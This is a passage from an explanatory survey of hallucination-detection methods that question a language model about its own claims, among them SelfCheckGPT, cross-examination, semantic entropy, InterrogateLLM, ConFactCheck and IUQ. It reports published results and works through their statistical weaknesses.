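The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The formula assumes that half of all sentences are false, and that passages agree with a true sentence 80 percent of the time and disagree with a false one equally often. The 4 in the formula is the ratio of 80 to 20.

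A small majority of matches or mismatches is enough to push the score close to 0 or 1. With 12 full matches and 8 full mismatches, the plain share of mismatches is 0.40, but the formula gives 1/257, or about 0.004. If the numbers are reversed, it gives 0.996. The formula treats the passages as independent evidence, which they aren't if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged all 1,908 sentences and found 73 percent at least partly inaccurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100, for finding inaccurate sentences. The last column covers the harder task of finding sentences with major errors, leaving out passages that were entirely invented.

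| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.26 | 40.06 |
| Rarest word | 85.63 | 41.04 |
| Entailment model | 92.50 | 45.17 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 93.42 | 53.19 |

The rarest-word method finds the word in a sentence that appears least often across all the passages. It needs no question generator or reading model, but it did slightly better than the question-based method on both tasks. Asking ChatGPT to judge whether each new passage supported the sentence worked best.

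The new passages were not the main limit on the question method. When Manakul and colleagues replaced them with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the method scored 84.18 on the first task, almost the same as before. On the harder task, its score rose from 40.06 to 45.40, while the score for ChatGPT as judge rose from 53.19 to 65.26. The question method apparently couldn't make full use of better evidence. Its small trained models may partly explain this, but the entailment model was also a small trained model and did much better.

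### LM vs LM: cross-examination

A checker with a fixed list of questions can't follow up on a suspicious answer. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed cross-examination from the courtroom. One model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about its claim and looks for contradictions in the answers. The same model can play both roles with different prompts.

The examiner reads the claim and writes several questions. After the examinee answers, the examiner can ask up to five rounds of follow-up questions. It then declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, which happened for 9 to 15 percent of claims, the program rejects the claim.

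In one example, the examinee claims that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When asked who the god of marriage is, it names Hymenaeus, and it describes Hera as the goddess of marriage. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the claim.

In this design, the examinee has access to its claim when it answers. Each question comes with an instruction to answer questions "regarding your claim", and the prompts include the output of earlier rounds. The examinee can therefore produce answers that support its claim without recalling the facts again.

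Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four collections and had the examinee turn its answers into claims. The table shows results for GPT-3 examining itself. All figures except those in the first row are F1 scores for finding wrong claims, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that were wrong | 20.2% | 25.8% | 49.9% | 56.1% |
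| Rejecting every claim | 33.6 | 41.0 | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| One examination, no follow-up questions | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| One examination | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Majority vote of three examinations | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

The paper doesn't include the row for rejecting every claim, but it follows from the first row, because precision would equal the share of wrong claims and recall would be 100 percent. F1 is misleading when errors are common. On PopQA, a single examination scored only 0.3 points above rejecting every claim, but it was more useful because about 75 percent of the claims it rejected were wrong, compared with 56 percent of all claims.

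In a single examination, follow-up questions raised F1 by a point or less on three collections and by 3.9 points on PopQA. Repeating the examination and voting added between 4 and 10 points. The paper credits much of the success to follow-up questions because F1 on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them, but 78.0 is the score for three examinations with a vote. Those examinations differ because the examiner words its follow-up questions with some randomness, so removing the follow-ups also leaves little to vote on.

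Examining a model with questions about its claims revealed errors that it otherwise missed. When asked only whether it was sure, GPT-3 expressed doubt about 18 to 23 percent of its wrong claims, while one examination caught 65 to 70 percent. When ChatGPT examined itself three times, it caught 76 to 84 percent of its wrong claims, and 82 to 87 percent of the claims it rejected were wrong.

ChatGPT also rejected 87 to 99 percent of claims it had made up on request, such as one that placed Fontenay in Antarctica. These invented claims are easier to catch than unintended errors, because a model asked for a false answer can often give the true one too.

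The researchers read 96 examinations to see what went wrong. In about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question incorrectly. For example, one examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and repeated the number when asked. It may have learned the wrong number, or it may have repeated the number because the claim was in the prompt. Asking the question in a separate prompt, as the factored version of Chain-of-Verification does, would help distinguish these two explanations.

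### Tests on newer models

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, come close to directly testing whether hiding the draft still helps. They asked eight openly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, to check their own solutions to problems in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. The models flagged 55 percent of their wrong solutions when they could see the solution while checking. They flagged 59 percent when they wrote checking questions, answered each without seeing the solution and then judged the solution against those answers. They left the same share of correct solutions unflagged with both methods.

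The questions and the hiding together produced a gain of 4 points. The researchers also ran the full method, including the rewriting, for up to 10 rounds, but it barely improved Llama 70B or Qwen 32B. In that version, the model received each question without the original problem, so some questions may have lacked necessary details.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which averages results over several models, reports larger gains on some tasks. Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 80.8 to 83.0 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but asking the models to reason step by step gave 83.3 percent. On a test of common sense, Chain-of-Verification lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

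The biggest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6 to 37.4 percent. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing should score about 25 percent. The lower starting score suggests that some first answers failed for reasons other than lack of knowledge, such as their format, and that fixing this produced part of the gain. The paper also lists only one call to the model per problem for Chain-of-Verification, at least on mathematics. If that is right, the model wrote the draft, questions and answers in a single response, with the draft in its context throughout.

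Tie and colleagues also measured how often the method corrects wrong answers and makes right ones wrong. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the checker, it corrected 52.1 percent of wrong HotpotQA answers and made 6.7 percent of right ones wrong. At those rates, the check improves accuracy only if fewer than about 89 percent of the original answers are right, since 52.1 / (52.1 + 6.7) = 0.886. Claude's own first answers were right 88.3 percent of the time, so it would gain almost nothing. The rates could differ for Claude's own answers, because the answers in this test came from several models. At given rates, any model gains less from the check as its first answers become more accurate, because it has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the check could make wrong.

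A model can also be trained to check its own answers. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes training examples in which a model answers a trivia question, answers a related checking question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question conflict, the example ends with the model declining to answer. Some of these steps contain false statements, so the training skips them to avoid teaching the model its own mistakes.

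On a set of trivia questions, one form of this training reduced the share that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, answered wrongly from 22.0 to 9.7 percent. Correct answers fell from 77.0 to 74.3 percent, and the model declined to answer most of the rest. Sampling several answers and declining when they disagreed did nearly as well for this model, with 11.3 percent wrong and 74.0 percent correct. The trained model writes its first answer, the check and the second answer in one text, so the first answer is in its context during the check. The answers it was trained on, however, came from prompts that left the first answer out.

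## 2024: Asking each question several times and measuring disagreement

A single new answer can match or differ from the draft by chance. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues had the model answer each checking question several times and measured how much the answers disagreed. They were looking for confabulations, which vary from one attempt to the next. For example, given the same prompt asking what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may sometimes name the right protein mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

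SelfCheckGPT had compared a draft with 20 new passages, but those passages did not always mention the detail being checked. Asking a specific question makes the model address that detail every time.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as more outcomes become about equally likely. Entropy is misleading when applied to a model's exact words, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as three different outcomes. Semantic entropy first groups the answers into clusters by meaning, then measures the entropy over the clusters.

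Under the standard rule, two answers belong in the same cluster if each implies the other. As in Q², the entailment model receives the question with each answer. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first answer in every existing cluster. An answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster.

If the model reveals the probability of each answer, the program adds up the probabilities within a cluster. GPT-4 did not reveal them at the time, so Farquhar and colleagues used a discrete version that only counts answers:

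SE = −Σ (nᵢ / N) ln(nᵢ / N)

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in cluster i, N is the total number of answers, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all the clusters.

Clustering can separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. Llama 2 70B was asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the program put the answers in different clusters, and the score wrongly indicated a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the program had merged "brain" and "central nervous system" as answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

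For biographies, they used a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. They loosened it because DeBERTa, the small entailment model they used there, missed some matches that larger models caught. The looser rule would group the two BSkyB answers together.

It can also make the entropy depend on the order of the answers, if the program compares each answer only with the first one in a cluster. For example, "1898" fits with both "March 5, 1898" and "March 6, 1898", but those two dates contradict each other. If "1898" comes first, all three answers join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "March 5, 1898" comes first, the March 6 answer gets its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64.

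### From a biography to a set of questions

A biography contains many claims, so the program can't treat it as one answer. It asks questions about the claims instead, because a question fixes the topic, and the remaining variation in the answers is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact. Farquhar and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to have the model rewrite each sentence several times, given the text before it, and measure how much the versions differ. One version may describe the person's family and the next their profession, even though the model knows both facts and is unsure only about which to mention first.

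Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. A language model writes six questions that each claim might have answered, in two batches of three.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times.
4. The program clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes the entropy of the four items.
5. It averages the entropy over the six questions to get a score for the claim.

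A high score means the claim is probably a confabulation. Each claim requires 18 new answers, so the 150 claims in the test required 900 questions and 2,700 answers.

### What four items can show

With four items, each question can receive only five scores. The values below were calculated for this reference from the discrete formula. In the examples, the claim is that Ana Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931.

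| Sizes of the clusters | Entropy | New answers that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1931, 1931, 1931 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.56 | 1931, 1931, 1934 *or* 1934, 1934, 1934 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.69 | 1931, 1934, 1934 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 1.04 | 1931, 1934, 1936 *or* 1934, 1934, 1936 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.39 | 1934, 1936, 1938 |

For the second row, the calculation is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 0.216 + 0.347 ≈ 0.56.

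That row covers two different situations. In one, two of the three new answers support the claim and one differs. In the other, all three agree with each other and contradict the claim. Both get the same score because entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on which one contains the claim. The unanimous contradiction even gets a lower score than the third row, where one new answer supports the claim. Counting the new answers that match the claim would distinguish the two situations, giving two in the first and zero in the second.

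Farquhar and colleagues include the claim to keep the score tied to what the biography said and to help detect questions that the model has interpreted differently from the original text. Including it does help, because three answers of "1934" would otherwise have an entropy of 0 and the claim would look safe. But the entropy rises to 0.56 whether the claim is false or the question was about a different event. The round-trip filter in QAGS discards a question that seems to be about something else, whereas here such a question counts against the claim.

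Averaging over six questions reduces the effect of a bad question, but it can also hide the result of a good one. Suppose only one question asks about the year, and the model gives three different wrong years. That question scores 1.39. If the other five, about the founder and the clinic, all score 0, the average is 0.23. A true claim with one stray answer to every question would average 0.56 and look more suspicious. *TRUE* had found the same weakness in the averages that Q² uses.

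Four items also give a rough estimate of the model's uncertainty. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses the same formula and notes that the formula tends to underestimate entropy in small samples. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time. The true entropy is 0.50, but random samples of four answers average 0.35, and about 41 percent of such samples contain no disagreement. This matters less for ranking claims than for interpreting a single score, because every question has the same number of items.

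### What the question writer and the answerer see

The model that writes the questions receives the claim and the biography up to that point. Its instructions are to write varied questions with short answers, such as a name or place, to avoid yes/no questions, and to leave specific facts from the claim out of the questions. These instructions reduce answer leakage and inherited errors.

The same instructions can make a question vague. "What institution did she establish?" uses no specific fact from the clinic claim. But if Ruiz also founded a nursing school, the model may name the school in one answer and the clinic in another. Both answers would be right, but the difference between them would raise the entropy.

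Farquhar and colleagues say that the questions are not always well targeted and that the difficulty of writing them is the main source of errors in the procedure. They run the prompt twice because a batch sometimes misses an obvious aspect of the claim. They had no such trouble splitting the text into claims, and agreed with the model's list for every biography.

The answerer's prompt also includes the user's original request, the biography up to that point, and a statement that the next sentence should answer the new question. This context lets the model identify "she" in a question like "When did she found the clinic?" and answer it.

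It also makes the answers less independent of the draft than in the factored version of Chain-of-Verification, which sends each question alone. Suppose the biography has already said that Ruiz returned to Lisbon in 1929 and opened her clinic two years later. The model can work out 1931 from that sentence, even if the sentence is made up. All three answers will then agree with the claim because the draft implies it, whether or not the model has any other information about Ruiz.

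GPT-4 often declined to answer these questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", the program gives that question the maximum uncertainty. That makes sense when the model included a detail in the biography but doesn't give it when asked. But the model may also decline because the question is badly written, and the program still penalizes the claim. One maximum score among six questions adds 0.23 to the average, so an otherwise consistent claim would need several to look bad. The rule searches for particular words, so it would miss a refusal such as "I can't say".

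### The test on GPT-4's biographies

For the test, GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people. Farquhar and colleagues chose people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere, which probably made confabulation more likely than for famous people. They labeled the 150 extracted claims by hand and found 45 false.

They compared semantic entropy with two simpler checks:

- **Self-check.** The model sees the claim and the text before it, and says whether the claim is likely to be true.
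- **P(True).** The model sees a generated question, the new answers as "brainstormed ideas" and the original answer, and says whether the original answer is true. The program asks ten times and uses the share of yes replies as the score.

P(True) is the more informative comparison because it also uses generated questions and repeated answers. The main difference is that semantic entropy measures how much the answers disagree, while P(True) has the model weigh them. The self-check is at a disadvantage because a single yes or no sorts the claims into only two groups and can't rank them within a group.

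Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either, and a higher AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve. That curve shows the accuracy of the remaining claims as more of the most suspicious ones are discarded. In this test, 70 percent of the claims were true. Discarding 20 percent of the claims, or 30, would raise accuracy to 87.5 percent if every discarded claim were false.

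At that point, P(True) moved slightly ahead. Semantic entropy was better at identifying the first claims to discard, but not at every cut-off. P(True)'s lead may not mean much, because each claim counts for 0.8 percentage points when 120 remain.

The test's small size also limits how precisely it can measure AUROC. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, even if the claims are independent. Claims from the same biography probably aren't independent, because a model that knows little about a person is likely to make several mistakes about them.

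### Results for questions with short answers

The paper's best-known figure, an average AUROC of 0.790, comes from a different experiment. Farquhar and colleagues gave six open models questions from five existing collections covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic. The models answered in a sentence, without any source text, and the program computed semantic entropy from ten answers to each question.

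| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning raised the score by about 0.10, the difference between the first and third rows. Semantic entropy did about equally well for all the model families, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81.

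These results don't test how well the method writes questions, because the collections already contained them. The 0.790 is therefore weak evidence of how well the method checks a biography, where writing the questions caused most of the errors. The version of P(True) used here is also slightly different. Its prompt includes up to 20 solved examples, and it reads the probability of "True" directly. It improved as the models got larger, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive with very capable models.

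Farquhar and colleagues estimate that, for an ordinary question, the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. This includes both generating the extra answers and comparing them. They consider about five answers enough for most purposes.

### A larger test on newer models

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, ran the question-based method on 7,407 claims, about 50 times as many as in the original test. The claims came from biographies and other short factual texts, many about obscure subjects, that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote without search. About 28 percent of DeepSeek's claims and 25 percent of Gemini's were false.

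The table gives the AUROC for each model on two sets of subjects, one from FActScore and the other from PopQA.

| Method | DeepSeek, FActScore | DeepSeek, PopQA | Gemini, FActScore | Gemini, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, with a model as judge | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Stating a confidence level for each claim | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
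| Semantic entropy with generated questions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| SeSE | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy beat P(True) by 0.06 to 0.07 in every column, which is much firmer evidence than the original 150 claims could provide. But this test used a weaker form of P(True) that asked the model ten times whether a claim was true, without showing it any new answers. The results therefore don't show whether the original form performs as well as semantic entropy on newer models.

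As with FActScore, the labels depend on Wikipedia. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 compared each claim with it, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed. One text said that Danny Faure had focused on economic reforms as president of Seychelles. This claim is labeled "false" because Wikipedia records the reforms only during his time as finance minister, although he could also have focused on reform as president.

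Zhao and colleagues' method, SeSE, uses no questions for long texts. The model writes ten new versions of the whole text, and GPT-5-mini judges which versions support each claim. SeSE then builds a network linking each claim to the versions that support it. It assigns low uncertainty to claims in densely connected parts of the network and high uncertainty to claims on the periphery.

This approach partly avoids the problem with rewriting single sentences, because a fact counts wherever it appears in a new version. A true fact can still be missing from most versions, but SeSE scored 0.01 to 0.06 higher than the question-based method. It also needs fewer model calls. For a text with 20 claims, SeSE requires ten new versions and 200 judgments of support, while the question-based method at its original settings requires 40 requests for questions and 360 for answers before any clustering.

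SelfCheckGPT also uses judgments about which new versions support a claim, but it did far worse than SeSE. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's structure, which a simple count of supporting versions does not capture.

They also show what semantic entropy misses when it treats all clusters as equally different. Two Llama models each answered "Where was Albert Einstein born?" ten times:

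| Number of answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ulm, Germany | Ulm, Germany |
| 3 | Baden-Württemberg, Germany | Bern, Switzerland |
| 2 | Germany | Vienna, Austria |

The first model's answers are all correct and differ only in detail, while the second model's contradict each other. Yet their semantic entropy is nearly the same, at 1.39 bits for the first model and 1.34 bits for the second (a bit is 0.69 of the unit used in the earlier tables).

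For short answers like these, SeSE builds a network from how strongly each answer implies the others, then arranges the answers in nested groups. A more regular arrangement takes less information to describe and gets a lower score. The first model scores 1.60 bits and the second 2.05. The looser clustering rule for biographies would also help here, because "Ulm, Germany" implies "Germany" and doesn't contradict it.

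Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, report weaker results for another long-text version of semantic entropy. They used it to look for invented names, dates and other details in text by two Llama models. On general factual prompts, the AUROC was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.71 for the larger one. On medical prompts it was 0.65 and 0.60, and on short trivia questions it was 0.91 and 0.81.

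Simple classifiers that read the model's internal state reached 0.85 to 0.87 on both kinds of long text. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues) likewise reports that such a classifier can perform about as well as repeated sampling while using a single sample. Unlike semantic entropy computed from answers alone, these classifiers need labeled training data and access to the model's internals.

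### Rebuilding the question from the answer

Semantic entropy compares several answers to the same question. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) instead has a model guess the question from the answer, then compares the result with the original question. Suppose a user asks who acted in the 1995 film *Jumanji*, and the model lists the cast of another film. A model that sees only that list and has to guess the question will probably name the other film.

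The method prompts a model with a few example questions and answers, followed by the user's question. After the model answers, the program reverses each example so that the answer comes before the question, and adds the new answer at the end. A model then writes the missing question five times, choosing words more randomly each time.

The program compares the questions using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. If the average similarity between the five new questions and the original is below 0.91, the program flags the answer as a hallucination.

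Yehuda and colleagues tested their method on questions about the casts of films and about the authors and publication years of books. They counted a cast list as wrong if it overlapped with the true list by less than 80 percent. The table compares their method's AUROC with SelfCheckGPT's. The last column averages over questions rebuilt by all three models tested.

| Answers being checked | SelfCheckGPT | Same model rebuilds the question | Three models rebuild it |
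|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| Llama 2 7B, films | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| GPT-3, books | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 7B, books | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Llama 2 13B, books | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.807 |

When the same model did both jobs, the method beat SelfCheckGPT in five of the six rows, but never by more than 0.035. For the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from adding other models, including GPT-3, which made fewer mistakes on these questions than either Llama model.

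A much simpler check used the embedding model to compare the original question directly with the answer. It did surprisingly well on films, scoring 0.71 to 0.77, but scored only 0.53 to 0.64 on books.

Yehuda and colleagues noticed that SelfCheckGPT's new samples often repeated the original mistake. Asking a model to work back from its answer to the question is a different task, so the model may not repeat the mistake. Sometimes it still did, and recovered the original question from an answer it had invented. Using several models made this less common.

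The method also depends on the answer pointing to a single question. A cast list usually identifies one film, but "1931" could answer many questions besides the one about Ana Ruiz's clinic, so a correct year would look like a hallucination. The method can miss errors in long answers. For example, a cast list with one invented actor still leads back to the right film.

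## 2025–2026: Two self-questioning methods tested against cheaper checks

Checking one claim with semantic entropy takes 18 new answers, and a biography can contain dozens of claims. Simpler checks need less computation. A program can ask the model whether a claim is true, or have it write the whole text again a few times and see whether the claim recurs. Two newer methods still question the model about its own statements. ConFactCheck limits computation by asking each question only once. Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, or IUQ, uses more computation on questioning to catch errors that recur when the model rewrites a text.

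### ConFactCheck

ConFactCheck, from Gupta and colleagues, is the method behind the earlier example about Argentina's World Cup wins. It has five steps:

1. Software works out what each pronoun refers to, splits the text into sentences and tags the names, dates and similar items in each.
2. A small trained question generator writes one question per tagged item.
3. A language model answers each question without seeing the draft. It runs at a low temperature, a setting that makes it favor the most probable words.
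4. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges whether each new answer matches the tagged item.
5. For each match, a statistical test estimates whether the answering model was confident. If it wasn't, the program flags the item anyway.

A sentence's score is the share of its items that the program flags.

The judge is instructed to accept abbreviations, synonyms and shorter forms of a name, so "UCLA" matches "University of California, Los Angeles". One person who compared the items in 75 texts agreed with the judge about 90 to 93 percent of the time. But the judge receives only the pairs of answers, without the questions, so it can't use the fact that "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" both answer a question about where archaeologists found some birds.

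In the World Cup example, the question about the years exposes the false 2006, which should be 2022. But the question generator reads the whole sentence, so its question about the country could be "Who won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006?" This has no correct answer, because Argentina won in 1978 and 1986 but Italy won in 2006. If the model answers "Argentina", it has overlooked the false year. If it answers "Italy" or objects to the question, the program flags "Argentina", even though that name is correct.

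The method can also flag a true sentence. In a hypothetical example from the paper, the sentence states that Argentina won the World Cup in 2022. One of the questions is "When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup?", which has three right answers. The model lists all three years, and the judge marks them as not matching "2022". The confidence test then flags a second of the sentence's three items, "Argentina", although the model had named the right country.

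### What five probabilities can show

At each step in writing an answer, a model gives every possible next token a probability. ConFactCheck takes the five highest probabilities, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare them with a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. If the p-value is below 0.05, ConFactCheck takes this as evidence that the probabilities are uneven and the model was therefore confident. Otherwise, it flags the item.

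The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the share of observations below each value and the share that the reference distribution predicts. It is meant for independent observations, such as the heights of five people. Five token probabilities aren't independent, because they describe a single choice and have to add up to 1.

The paper doesn't specify which form of the test it uses, and the standard forms give odd results here. One form treats the five probabilities as random draws from the range 0 to 1, and its p-value falls below 0.05 only if the gap exceeds 0.563.

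| Five probabilities | Largest gap | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.0008 | Confident |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.09 | Flagged |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0006 | Confident |

The last row is the case that the test should catch, a model with no preference among five tokens, and it passes as confident.

Another form of the test compares the five probabilities with five copies of 0.20. Its exact p-value would fall below 0.05 only if all five probabilities were above 0.20 or all five were below it. That is impossible when they add up to 1, so this form would flag every item. The code could instead compare running totals of the probabilities, which would work roughly as intended. But the test would then effectively be a cut-off on how much probability the top tokens have, and the 0.05 level would lose its usual meaning.

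Token probabilities also reflect wording. Even if all of a model's likely answers name the same country, it may split the probability of the first word between "Argentina" and "The". Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, give this as a reason token probabilities failed to separate true from false claims in long texts.

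Even so, the confidence test improved ConFactCheck's results on short answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve on three sets of questions, from 0.66 to 0.73, 0.79 to 0.83 and 0.56 to 0.66. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the gains were only 0.01 to 0.03. The test can only add flags, so it can't correct a false alarm like the one about 2022.

### How ConFactCheck compares with its rivals

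Gupta and colleagues tested the two models on short factual questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and WebQA, and on WikiBio, the set of GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Test set and model | ConFactCheck | SelfCheckGPT, model as judge | SelfCheckGPT, multiple choice | SAC³ | INSIDE | HaDes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
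| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| WebQA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| WebQA, Qwen | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| WikiBio, Llama | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.83 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
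| WikiBio, Qwen | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

SAC³ rewords the original question and compares the answers. INSIDE compares a model's internal representations of several answers, and HaDes uses features such as word probabilities.

The method that scores closest to ConFactCheck is the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a model to judge whether each of 20 new texts supports a sentence. This version scores higher than ConFactCheck in four of the eight comparisons, the same in one and lower in three, and both methods average 0.785. Its largest lead is on the biographies, where it scores 0.92 with Llama and ConFactCheck scores 0.86. ConFactCheck scores higher in all eight comparisons than the multiple-choice version of SelfCheckGPT, which also generates questions.

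Random guessing would score about 0.73 on the biographies because errors are so common there. For the question sets, the paper gives error rates only in a separate test of three Phi-3 models. On Natural Questions, ConFactCheck scored 0.69 with the smallest model and 0.71 with the largest. Because 65 percent of the smallest model's answers were wrong, compared with 54 percent of the largest model's, the method beat guessing by 0.04 with the smallest model and by 0.17 with the largest.

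When the researchers replaced the tagged names and dates with words picked at random from the sentence, the average over the three question sets and both models fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. If questions about random words work almost as well, the score may mostly reflect how well the model knows the subject. The researchers measured only whether the method classified whole answers or sentences correctly, although they present its ability to locate errors as a strength.

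In the other comparison, they replaced the language model judge with token F1, which measures word overlap, and counted two answers as a match above a fixed cut-off. With Llama and the strictest cut-off they tried, token F1 scored 0.66, 0.80 and 0.57. The judge had scored 0.66, 0.79 and 0.56 before the confidence test. If the token F1 scores were also calculated without that test, as seems to be the case, the judge added nothing on these short answers. It would probably help more with longer or more freely worded answers.

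ConFactCheck's clearest benefit is its efficiency. On Natural Questions, it needed an average of 3.8 calls to a large model per answer, 2.8 for the questions and one for the judge. SelfCheckGPT needed 20 new samples and then a judgment of each. With Llama, ConFactCheck took 9.5 seconds and SelfCheckGPT took 13.4. But the difference in time comes mostly from the number of samples. On WebQA, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54 with either 5 or 20 samples, and with 5 it took 8.4 seconds, slightly less than ConFactCheck's 8.8.

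### Facts invented to fit a story

Checks that compare several versions of a text assume that true details recur and invented ones vary. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) points out that invented details can also recur, because a model chooses each word to fit the words before it. If it begins a biography by wrongly calling someone an architect, it will go on to add buildings, a firm and perhaps some prizes. Other versions that start from the same mistake will contain similar inventions, so the false details will seem confirmed.

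Their example is Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect who founded a firm called Baxter Byrne Associates and worked on a building called Arkangel Tower. All 11 claims in the biography were false, yet three of the five versions the model wrote supported the claim that he was an Irish architect.

IUQ questions the model without showing it the story. When asked only for Byrne's profession, Llama answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. Those answers were also wrong, but their inconsistency revealed the model's uncertainty.

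The same model carries out every step:

1. It writes five versions of the text and splits each into claims.
2. It writes up to three questions about each claim.
3. It answers each question three times. It sees the user's original request but not the text it wrote.
4. It estimates how much those answers contradict the claim and the claims before it.

The result is a faithfulness score for each claim:

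F(cᵢ) = 1 − (1 / |Qᵢ|) Σ X(A_q, C≤ᵢ)

cᵢ is the claim in position i, and |Qᵢ| is the number of questions about it. A_q is the set of answers to question q, and C≤ᵢ contains all the claims up to and including cᵢ. X is the estimated contradiction, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over the questions. Faithfulness here means agreement with what the model answers when questioned separately, not agreement with the facts.

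For the claim about Byrne's profession, the model scored the contradiction as 1 for both "civil engineer" answers and 0.5 for "architect". The average is 0.83, so the claim's faithfulness is 0.17. The 0.5 is hard to justify, because "architect" doesn't contradict "Irish architect". A score of 0 would have raised the faithfulness to 0.33.

The wording of the prompt could cause a bigger problem, because the model has to report what percentage of the context contradicts the answer. If an answer fits nine of the ten claims in a text and contradicts the other, a literal reply would be 10 percent. The answer would then get a faithfulness score of 0.9, even though the model had found a contradiction.

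Another invented claim in Byrne's biography was an architecture prize. The question "What award has Rory received?" allows several answers, so when the model named other prizes, it mostly didn't count them as contradictions, and the claim's faithfulness was 0.72. No other version of the biography mentioned the prize, so counting how many versions included it exposed an error that the questions missed.

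### A final score that doesn't work as printed

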